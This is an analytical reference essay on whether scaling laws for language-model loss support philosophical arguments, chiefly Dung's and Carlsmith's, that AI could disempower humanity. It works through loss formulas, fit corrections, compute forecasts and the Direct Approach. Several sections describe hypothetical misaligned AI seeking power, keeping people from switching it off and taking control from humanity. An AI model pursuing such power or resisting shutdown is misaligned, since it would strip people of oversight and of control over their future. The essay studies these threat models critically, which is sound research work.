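# From falling prediction loss to AI that could disempower humanity: what the inference assumes

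## The disempowerment argument and the step this reference examines

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its predictions improve in a regular way as developers give it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more text and more computation. Researchers call the formulas fitted to this improvement scaling laws. A number of philosophers and AI researchers argue that AI could disempower humanity within this century, and perhaps much sooner, meaning that people would permanently lose the ability to determine their own future. The case for expecting such AI soon often relies on the fact that larger models keep getting better, but the scaling laws measure only improvement at predicting text, and the disempowerment argument requires improvement in much more than that.

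### Loss, pretraining and post-training

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the string, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprise at the token that actually comes next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The model's loss, or cross-entropy loss, is its average surprise over many tokens of text it was not trained on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss as its main measure of performance.

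Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.8 at the next. The surprises are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, so the average loss is about 0.46 nats per token. A better model that gave the right token 0.8 both times would have a loss of 0.22. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of about 10.8. Some authors use bits instead, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* explains a bit as one yes-no question on the way to the right answer, so a token with probability 0.5 corresponds to one question. Others report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. For the first model above it is about 1.58, as if the model were choosing at each step among 1.58 equally likely tokens.

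No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly random. For example, the words "my phone number is" don't determine the digits that follow. Researchers call the loss from this randomness the irreducible loss. The rest, which a better model could remove, is the reducible loss.

Developers lower the loss during pretraining, the first stage of training. The model processes enormous amounts of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make it assign a higher probability to the token that comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to be helpful or complete tasks. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues describe this stage. In their fits, for instance, doubling the number of parameters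 lowers the loss by about 5%.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Finally, developers add software called scaffolding, which lets the model plan ahead, pursue goals and operate other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when the model runs, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs.

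Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks pretraining loss still matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he holds that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. What a given loss implies about a model's abilities is therefore a practical question as well as a philosophical one.

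### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung has put the case for disempowerment in an unusually explicit form. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument runs, in paraphrase:

- P1. Humanity will be able, by 2100, to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
- P2. If humanity is able to build such AI by then, someone will build it.
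- P3. If someone builds it, at least some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
- P4. If misaligned AI of this power exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
- P5. If it tries, humanity will be disempowered by 2100.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Dung also invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises. The probability that all of them are true is a lower bound on the probability of disempowerment, because disempowerment could also happen in other ways, such as people deliberately using AI to seize power.

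For P2, Dung points to money and military competition, and to the tendency of algorithms and cheap computing power to spread. He argues that once one laboratory can build such a system, many companies and states soon can, and only one of them needs to be reckless enough to do it. To the objection that states have managed to restrain nuclear weapons, he replies that those weapons are different because they need large and visible projects, add little to economic growth, and are obviously dangerous to everyone. For P3, he argues that it is hard to specify what people want, and hard to make a model pursue it in situations far from its training. He adds that the builders of a system able to disempower humanity would get no second attempt.

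P4 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. The usual examples are power and self-preservation, since a system that controls its surroundings can do more of whatever it aims at and can't be switched off. Dung admits that human motives are a mix of competing drives, and that if artificial minds are equally messy, massive power-seeking can't be straightforwardly inferred. He thinks present training methods make such messiness less likely, but he doesn't rule it out.

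P5 is close to a tautology because Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, meaning that a system would succeed if it tried. Magnus Carlsen, the chess grandmaster, is capable of beating Dung at chess in this sense, though he might lose on purpose. By this definition, an AI that is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so will succeed, so P5 adds only the date. Any doubt about whether an AI could win against people who resist it is therefore a doubt about P1 rather than P5.

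### What supports the capability premise

P1 contains two claims: that a certain level of AI would suffice for disempowerment, and that humanity can reach that level by 2100.

For the first, Dung borrows a fairly modest threshold. He holds that many AI systems would meet it by outdoing people only in some domains that confer real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. He argues mainly by analogy that because humans control the fate of other mammals through superior cognitive abilities, beings with a comparable advantage over humans could control ours. He adds that AI works fast and without tiring, that whoever has enough computing power to train such a system can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, that it might speed up AI research, and that people may voluntarily hand it control of infrastructure.

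Scaling enters with the second claim, about what humanity can build. Dung's support for it consists of several separate observations:

- Progress has been fast. Over the five years before he wrote, performance improved greatly on virtually every benchmark of interest as models grew, and new abilities appeared.
- The level is already high. The distance from GPT-1 to GPT-4 seems to him greater than the distance from GPT-4 to human-level reasoning, so a halt just short of the human level would be a coincidence.
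- Nobody has identified an important ability that fails to improve with scale.
- Computation will be available. Dung relies on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the computation for the largest training runs grows by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100.

The forecast growth in computation is not fast by current standards. Training computation for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that pace ten orders of magnitude would take about fourteen years. Dung also argues that if scaling is insufficient, other breakthroughs may arrive before 2100, a period longer than the whole history of AI research so far. His case for P1 does not use expert surveys.

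Dung's argument relies only partly on the scaling laws, as he acknowledges. He cites the regular improvement that Kaplan and colleagues found, but says that it concerns next-token prediction, the task on which developers directly train the model, and that improvements in other abilities cannot be predicted. For those abilities, he relies on the record of benchmark scores and the absence of a known exception. He reasons inductively that because scale has brought better scores and new abilities so far, more scale will probably bring more of them, up to AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Dung calls the argument tentative, but he places the burden of proof on sceptics, who in his view should name the missing ability and explain why scale will not supply it.

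In a footnote, Dung answers the objection that language models are not agents by arguing that current systems differ from full agents only in degree, and that enough agency might emerge as planning and reasoning improve. Alternatively, developers have reasons to build agents on purpose.

### Carlsmith's three properties

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build a certain kind of AI; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) building it safely is much harder than building a version that merely looks attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended and damaging ways; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe.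 Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Carlsmith treats the growth from damaging incidents to full disempowerment as a separate premise, whereas Dung includes the struggle for control in the definition of "capable".

The AI in question must have three properties. Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world; Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, roughly as reliably as a person, what would follow if it got more computing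 power or kept people from switching it off, and it would use that understanding in its plans.

A real system can have one of these properties without another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but it knows only about the game, so it lacks strategic awareness. A text predictor like GPT-3 can write an excellent business plan on request, but Carlsmith says that this alone does not count as planning, since the system has to choose its outputs because they promote its objectives. He thinks the outputs need not settle whether something like planning goes on inside such a model while it produces text. He does expect economic pressure towards systems that plan and understand power, because these abilities are useful, building such systems may be the most efficient way to get other valuable work done, and the abilities may arise as by-products of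 sophistication.

Carlsmith discusses dates only briefly and relies on other people's forecasts. Cotra's model, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave a median of 54% for parity between humans and machines by 2040. In a 2017 survey, experts' median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording. For the full automation of labour by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls the survey answers notably inconsistent and advises against giving the numbers much weight. He puts the probability that the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070 at 65%. Scaling influences this part of the argument indirectly, through Cotra's model.

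### The gap between loss and power

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all the tokens in a body of text. Carlsmith's definitions concern what a system can do, what it uses its knowledge for, and how well it performs compared with the best people in fields that confer power. A forecast that the loss will fall does not describe any of these.

Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the scaling laws, saw early that it would be important to find out whether continued improvement in loss turns into improvement on relevant language tasks. They warned that smooth change in a total can hide large changes underneath, much as an economy's steady growth doesn't show which technologies produce it. Two years later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued as its main thesis that loss is predictable, and lower loss goes with better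 average performance across many tasks, but specific abilities are hard to foresee. The paper compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day.

The version that reached a wider public is *AI scaling myths* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argue that people who expect past trends to carry language models to artificial general intelligence have misread the research. Scaling laws "only quantify the decrease in perplexity", which they say is more or less irrelevant to users. Users care about new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor say no law or empirical regularity justifies confidence that these will keep appearing indefinitely. They suggest that new abilities might stop appearing if models mainly learn tasks that occur in their training data, because more data stops helping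 once every such task is already there. In a footnote, they grant that new abilities would be predictable if researchers found a measure that changes smoothly, but add that such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

The essay's forecasts have held up less well. It suggested that scaling might already be finished, and it took company chiefs' more modest talk as consistent with little further improvement. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist in 2025. These forecasts are separate from the essay's account of what a scaling law measures, which agrees with Dung's own caveat.

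The philosophers of science Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) draw the same distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. Their weak scaling hypothesis is that error falls as a power law of computation, and their strong one is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls. Observations could refute the weak hypothesis, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong one can't be refuted because it makes no exact prediction about which abilities will appear or when.

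### The inference as a chain

Written out in full, the route from loss curves to near-term disempowerment has five links:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers add computation and data.
2. Lower loss brings better performance on tasks other than predicting text.
3. Performance on short tasks extends to long, planned action.
4. Competence at long tasks extends to winning power against people and institutions that resist.
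5. All of this happens soon.

Each link needs a bridging assumption, a premise that the earlier links do not supply. Someone who expects the loss to keep falling assumes that a curve fitted to past models holds for larger ones, and that the money, chips and text to build them will exist. The move from loss to tasks assumes that the average improvement extends to the particular abilities that matter, and that post-training can bring them out. A model that answers questions well may still fail at a project that takes weeks, so the move to long action assumes that errors do not pile up and that the system can keep to a goal. The move to power assumes that a system that works well when nobody obstructs it will also do well against opponents who adapt. "Soon" adds an assumption about rates, which could be false even if all the others were true. Carlsmith takes "soon" to mean by 2070, and Dung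 takes it to mean by 2100.

The fourth link contains a further step, from AI systems gaining power to humanity losing control of its future. The first does not by itself imply the second, so this step needs its own argument. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly takes for granted that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow.

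The chain concerns only a system's abilities. Dung's P3 and P4 cover whether a capable system would want power, and a system could have either the ability or the tendency without the other. The conclusion could still be true if a link in the chain fails. Disempowerment could be near for reasons unrelated to loss, and some defenders of the near-term premise rely on such reasons.

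## What scaling laws predict and under what conditions

Scaling laws are the evidence for the first step in the inference, that loss keeps falling as developers add computation and data. Some have accurately predicted the losses of models far larger than any in the original measurements. But each law holds only for a particular training method, a particular body of text and a limited range of sizes, and none predicts when a given loss will be reached.

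### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula from which most later work starts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the losses they have measured.

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts worse than an ideal predictor. The third is the penalty for limited training, because the model has processed only D tokens and the algorithm has adjusted it only a finite number of times. Both penalties are power laws, so each doubling of N or D reduces its own penalty term by a fixed fraction. With α = 0.34, for instance, doubling the parameters removes 21% of the second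 term. It leaves the third term unchanged, so a developer who increases only N or only D soon gains very little.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People still quote these constants, but later work has corrected them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the constants fit them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for print increased the error. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which agrees with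 Hoffmann's other two methods.

Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00 nats per token, and Chinchilla 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by 0.057.

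### What ten times the computation buys

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation C has to trade model size N against data D. Compute-optimal training is the choice of N and D that gives the lowest loss for that C. Minimising the formula under the constraint C = 6ND makes N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the two penalty terms makes each proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so their sum, the reducible loss, shrinks at the same rate.

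With Hoffmann's exponents, αβ/(α+β) = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. Since 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, ten times the computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss. With the corrected exponents, the value is 0.178 and the reduction is about 34%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computation with Hoffmann's exponents and about 50 times with the corrected ones.

However, the reducible loss is a small part of the total. In the corrected fit, it is 0.157 nats out of 1.974 for Chinchilla. Ten times the computation would reduce it to about 0.104, which would lower the total loss by less than 3%.

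Researchers have since found that the formula itself can be improved. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data and gets almost the same constants as Besiroglu and colleagues, but reports that the formula fits relatively poorly. A neural network trained to predict the losses fits better and gives a compute exponent of 0.16.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to adding the two penalties, which assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In the measured losses, increasing size and data together helps more than this assumption implies. The paper therefore raises the sum to a power k, giving L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, where k = 1 is the old formula. On the paper's own grid of training runs, k was about 0.31, and the average error on three much larger runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second,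 public set of runs, the forecast error for the largest models fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, though errors elsewhere fell by about half or more. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) supports the same interaction between size and data with a separate family of models.

| Fit | Irreducible loss E | Compute exponent | Reducible loss removed by ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
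| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit to part of the same data | 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, old formula | 1.75 | 0.162 | 31% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, new formula | 1.14 | 0.105 | 21% |

The last two rows describe the same training runs. The new formula has a lower floor and approaches it more slowly, so the 21% is a share of a larger quantity. On the public set of runs, the floor drops from 0.45 to 0.03. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. Videau and colleagues therefore do not conclude that text has almost no randomness, and nobody can yet use such a fit to tell how much room for improvement remains.

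### What the fits hold fixed

The formula assumes a well-tuned training recipe at every size. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out that it gives no prediction for badly tuned runs. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, should fall over the course of a run on a schedule that matches the run's length. Mistakes in setting this schedule misled the field for two years. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. Partly for this reason, they advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the run and found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, a little over three.

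*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers instead train a smaller model on far more text because it costs less to run. The 30% or 34% figure does not apply to such models, and the old formula's errors are largest where model size and the amount of data are most out of balance.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code, and again found that model size and data had to grow at similar rates. They take this to mean that the result does not depend on the dataset, as long as the model sees the text only once. A developer who runs short of new text and repeats old text is therefore outside the conditions of the original fit.

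The test text also has to stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. When they tested their models on text unlike the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at about the same rate. Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) and argue that the clean trends come from averaging over different kinds of text, which hides gaps in performance between them. Losses on different test texts are not comparable. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that the figures OpenAI recently published start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, far below Hoffmann's supposed floor of 1.69, because OpenAI measures them on its own source code.

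The range of scales used for fitting is the condition that matters most for forecasting, because people use the formula to predict losses beyond that range. Some extrapolations have worked very well. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the best measured losses lie within 0.5% of the fitted compute-optimal curve, and further runs at larger budgets continue to follow it. *Meta Models* (2026) uses a harder case, a set of runs called Delphi in which the largest took 333 times as much computation as any run used for fitting. The Delphi team's earlier forecast for the seven largest runs missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149. The 0.149 error is nearly three times the reduction in loss that Chinchilla would get from ten times the computation, though the comparison is rough because the test text is different.

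One reason for such errors is that quite different constants can match the same runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four real sets of training runs for fits at least as good as the one that the standard procedure returns, then extended these fits to 300 times the largest computation in each set. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this difference comes from imperfect fitting, but better fitting does not always remove it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75. The usual error bars understate this uncertainty. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals that should have contained the true losses 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time.

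Kaplan and colleagues found that their scaling laws for computation and for data contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of the laws had to fail by then. They conjectured that the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats, might be the irreducible loss of language. But the contradiction arose because their recipe added data so slowly, and Hoffmann's recipe adds it much faster, so the apparent limit was at least partly a product of the recipe.

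### From computation to dates

None of these formulas includes time. They give the loss expected from a given amount of computation, so predicting when a model will reach that loss requires a separate forecast of how much companies will spend, how much computation each dollar will buy, and whether enough chips and electricity will be available. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the C in the formula is an idealised count of operations. The cost of those operations depends on the efficiency of the hardware and software that carry them out.

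Data requirements have to be forecast separately. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens by one of Hoffmann's methods and 94 trillion by another. For ten trillion parameters, the figures are 292 trillion and over 1,400 trillion. Some developers already plan for a data shortage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running small trials under the same data limits as the final run, because otherwise they would not predict the final run's results.

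Algorithmic progress means finding training recipes that reach the same loss with less computation. The Beam developers measure it by fitting a curve of loss against computation for a baseline recipe, training a model with the changed recipe, and calculating how much computation the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. If the baseline would have needed three times as much, the change has a compute efficiency of 3. They repeat this at several model sizes because a change that helps small models may help large ones less.

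How quickly loss falls depends heavily on how quickly computation grows and algorithms improve. In early 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training computation was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in computation. Under Besiroglu's exponents, the reducible loss would then halve about every 1.6 years. If computation stopped growing and only algorithms improved, halving would take about 3.5 years. The losses that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the evaluation group METR describing compute efficiency as a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research.

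Fast growth in computation also makes errors in the fits matter less to the forecast date. If computation grows twelvefold a year, underestimating or overestimating the required amount by a factor of 14 to 146 shifts the date by only one to two years. At 1.5-fold growth, the same errors shift it by six to twelve years. A near-term forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the investment boom lasts, and not much on the exact constants if it does.

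### Whether the returns are impressive

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the curves are evidence of very poor returns, though many people take their smoothness as a reason to expect great things from further scaling. The graphs in Kaplan's paper have logarithmic axes, which make a weak relationship look like a steady decline. In one of them, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while computation rises a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Kaplan's exponent for computation is 0.050, so the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it required grew that fast.

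Ord thinks the usual response, that algorithms are improving too, misses the point. A better algorithm reduces the computation needed for every level of accuracy by some factor but leaves the 20th-power relationship unchanged. He grants that progress per year has been impressive, but he attributes this to how quickly companies increased their inputs. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as the model before. Progress per dollar has probably been getting worse on most measures. The scaling laws are smooth and long-lasting, but they reliably describe increases in the computation needed for each improvement.

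The estimate that halving the loss takes a million times the computation is a good argument against treating regularity as a sign of high returns, and it applies to several defences of the near-term premise. It does not show that the returns are low in any sense that matters for disempowerment. The estimate depends on halving the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. If that floor is near 1.8, no amount of computation can halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, while halving the reducible part takes about 50 times the computation. The returns look different again in perplexity, which falls from about 403 to about 20 when the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats. These all describe the same curve, and choosing between them requires some idea of how much a reduction of one nat matters.

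Small differences in loss can matter a lot. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests and scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Kaplan and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If someone adds a string of random tokens to every test passage, every model's loss rises by the same amount, and the differences between models become a smaller share of it, although the models are no worse. The distance from the noise floor is therefore more meaningful than the total loss, and they suggest that even a small decrease in that distance could be a significant gain in quality. Some go further and argue that the last reductions matter most.

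Ord allows that effects in the world may scale much better than the loss does, which is a claim about the later steps of the inference. He suggests that this is why the heads of AI companies found the laws exciting, since there was room to increase spending many thousandfold and the result could be the automation of much human labour.

If developers keep supplying computation and new text, and keep their training recipes well tuned, the average loss on a fixed test text will very probably keep falling for at least another factor of a hundred or so in computation. The next step in the argument can use this forecast, but it covers only the average. A fall of 0.05 nats per token could come from a slight improvement on every token, or from a gain of 5 nats on one token in a hundred and no change on the rest. A gain of 5 nats makes the right token about 150 times more probable. If that token is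 the decisive step in a proof, the two cases are very different even though the average loss is the same.

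## Arguments that low enough loss must bring the needed abilities

Some writers think that if the loss falls far enough, it no longer matters how the gains are spread over tokens. People plan, reason and do science when they write, and on this view no model could predict their writing almost perfectly without being able to do the same. Two forecasting methods also estimate how much computation a sufficiently capable model would take.

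### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. A standard coding method uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten bits. Anyone with the same model can recover the text from the code. The average code length per token is about equal to the model's loss in bits, so lowering the loss is the same task as compressing the text further.

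The essayist Gwern Branwen based an argument for scaling on this idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3. His clearest example is arithmetic. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorising is easier early in training. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store, and with enough examples the easiest way to predict them all is to add. Branwen expects the same for logic and causal reasoning, because what people write depends on these too.

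He describes training as a series of stages, with illustrative losses in bits per character. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that learns how often letters and spaces occur gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. Learning which words go together brings the loss below 3, and the first sentences that make sense appear at around 2. After that the gains become tiny. Always continuing a sentence about Janelle with "she", rather than picking the pronoun at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in the text is alive ten sentences later lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

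Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". He argues that a model learns the easy regularities first, and that its remaining errors are those a person would avoid by thinking. He compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone can climb stairs and pick up a mug, and people differ mainly in rare choices, where one mistake among millions of decisions can put someone in prison.

Branwen long found the argument logically impeccable but unconvincing. Some algorithms solve intelligence in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might likewise have needed more text than exists, or models might have used all their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. The theory allowed for such a result, but it took an experiment to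 show that it happens in models people can afford to train.

### Whether prediction stops at the human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long held that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the writers' abilities. His reason is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Scientists write a results section after they have seen the results, while a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, since the predictor must know the speaker well enough to foresee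 which mistake comes next.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected that we can't infer much about how well a particular system will do a task from how hard the task is to do perfectly. Others defended a narrower version of his claim, that a model with human-level ability could still lower its loss by getting better, so training would continue to reward improvement. This narrower claim is right, and it removes one reason to think that language models can't become dangerously capable.

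The primes example also shows that the claim implies little about actual models. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor large products. The loss on the factors is reducible in principle, since the product determines them, but no foreseeable amount of ordinary training will remove it. Ordinary training might likewise fail to produce some abilities that matter for gaining power.

### The Direct Approach

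In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) try to quantify the argument by asking how long a model could pass for a human writer. Their method, developed at Epoch AI, is known as the Direct Approach.

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows how probable each token is under both hypotheses. If a token is twice as probable from the person, the odds that a person wrote the text double. On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions, so the judge keeps a running total of evidence. When a person did write the text, the average amount added per token is the model's surprise minus the surprise of a perfect predictor, which is the reducible loss. The judge can stop once the total reaches the logarithm of the required odds:

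number of tokens ≈ ln(required odds) / (L − E)

For odds of 100 to 1, the numerator is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. A reducible loss of 0.1 nats therefore gives a length of about 46 tokens, and a loss of 0.001 nats gives about 4,600. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length.

Real judges are worse than this, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a constant "slowdown factor" describes how much more slowly these judges accumulate evidence. The first row below uses the reducible loss that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for the Chinchilla model.

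| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens needed by an ideal judge | By a judge 10 times slower | By a judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.157 | 29 | 290 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 460 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 4,600 | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 46,000 | 230,000 |

The step from imitation to ability relies on an explicit assumption that a model is competent if its output can't be distinguished from a competent human's. If an expert can read entire scientific papers without being able to tell the model's from a scientist's, the model can presumably do the science. The result is meant as an upper bound on the computation needed, because a system, such as a Go program, can be competent without seeming human.

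Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model uses about 5,600 tokens as the length of an average paper. Its median forecast is 2029, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, applies the same method to a scaled-up GPT that follows the Chinchilla law and estimates that it would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly be a different kind of system.

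The conclusions differ so much because the method is extremely sensitive to its inputs. With Besiroglu's exponents, a model needs about 400,000 times the computation to last ten times as long. The result therefore depends heavily on the slowdown factor, which is how many times slower human judges are than an ideal judge. Epoch took this factor from an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a range of about 10 to 290 between the 15th and 85th percentiles. Liu estimates 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a bot, though this relies on a guess at GPT-4's loss. To pass for the length of a paper, a model needs a reducible loss of about 0.04 nats if judges are 50 times slower than ideal and 0.008 if they are 10 times slower. Reaching the lower loss takes over 8,000 times as much computation.

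The slowdown factor also weakens the link to competence. A less perceptive judge makes the test easier to pass, which brings the forecast date closer. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the overall approach elegant but suspects that people misread some evidence rather than just processing it slowly. If they miss a subtle error in the science, passing the test is weak evidence of scientific ability.

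Three further problems concern the loss itself:

- The method needs the reducible loss, which nobody can measure directly because the irreducible loss is uncertain. If the true floor is 0.01 nats below the fitted one, a model that seems to have 0.001 nats left really has 0.011, and an ideal judge needs about 420 tokens instead of 4,600.
- Developers measure loss on human text, but the judge in a real test may be reading the model's own output. Liu assumes that the two cases are about the same when the model is close to human. Suppose, though, that a model gives 1% of its probability at each step to tokens no person would write. This adds only 0.01 nats to its loss on human text, which implies a wait of 460 tokens, yet its own output contains such a token about once in every 100.
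- Sempere points out that a model might be nearly indistinguishable from a person most of the time and occasionally give itself away completely. If the whole reducible loss of 0.001 nats comes from a failure worth 50 nats on one token in 50,000, the judge has to wait about 50,000 tokens rather than 4,600. The model seems human for longer than the formula predicts, but it still lacks the ability that those tokens require.

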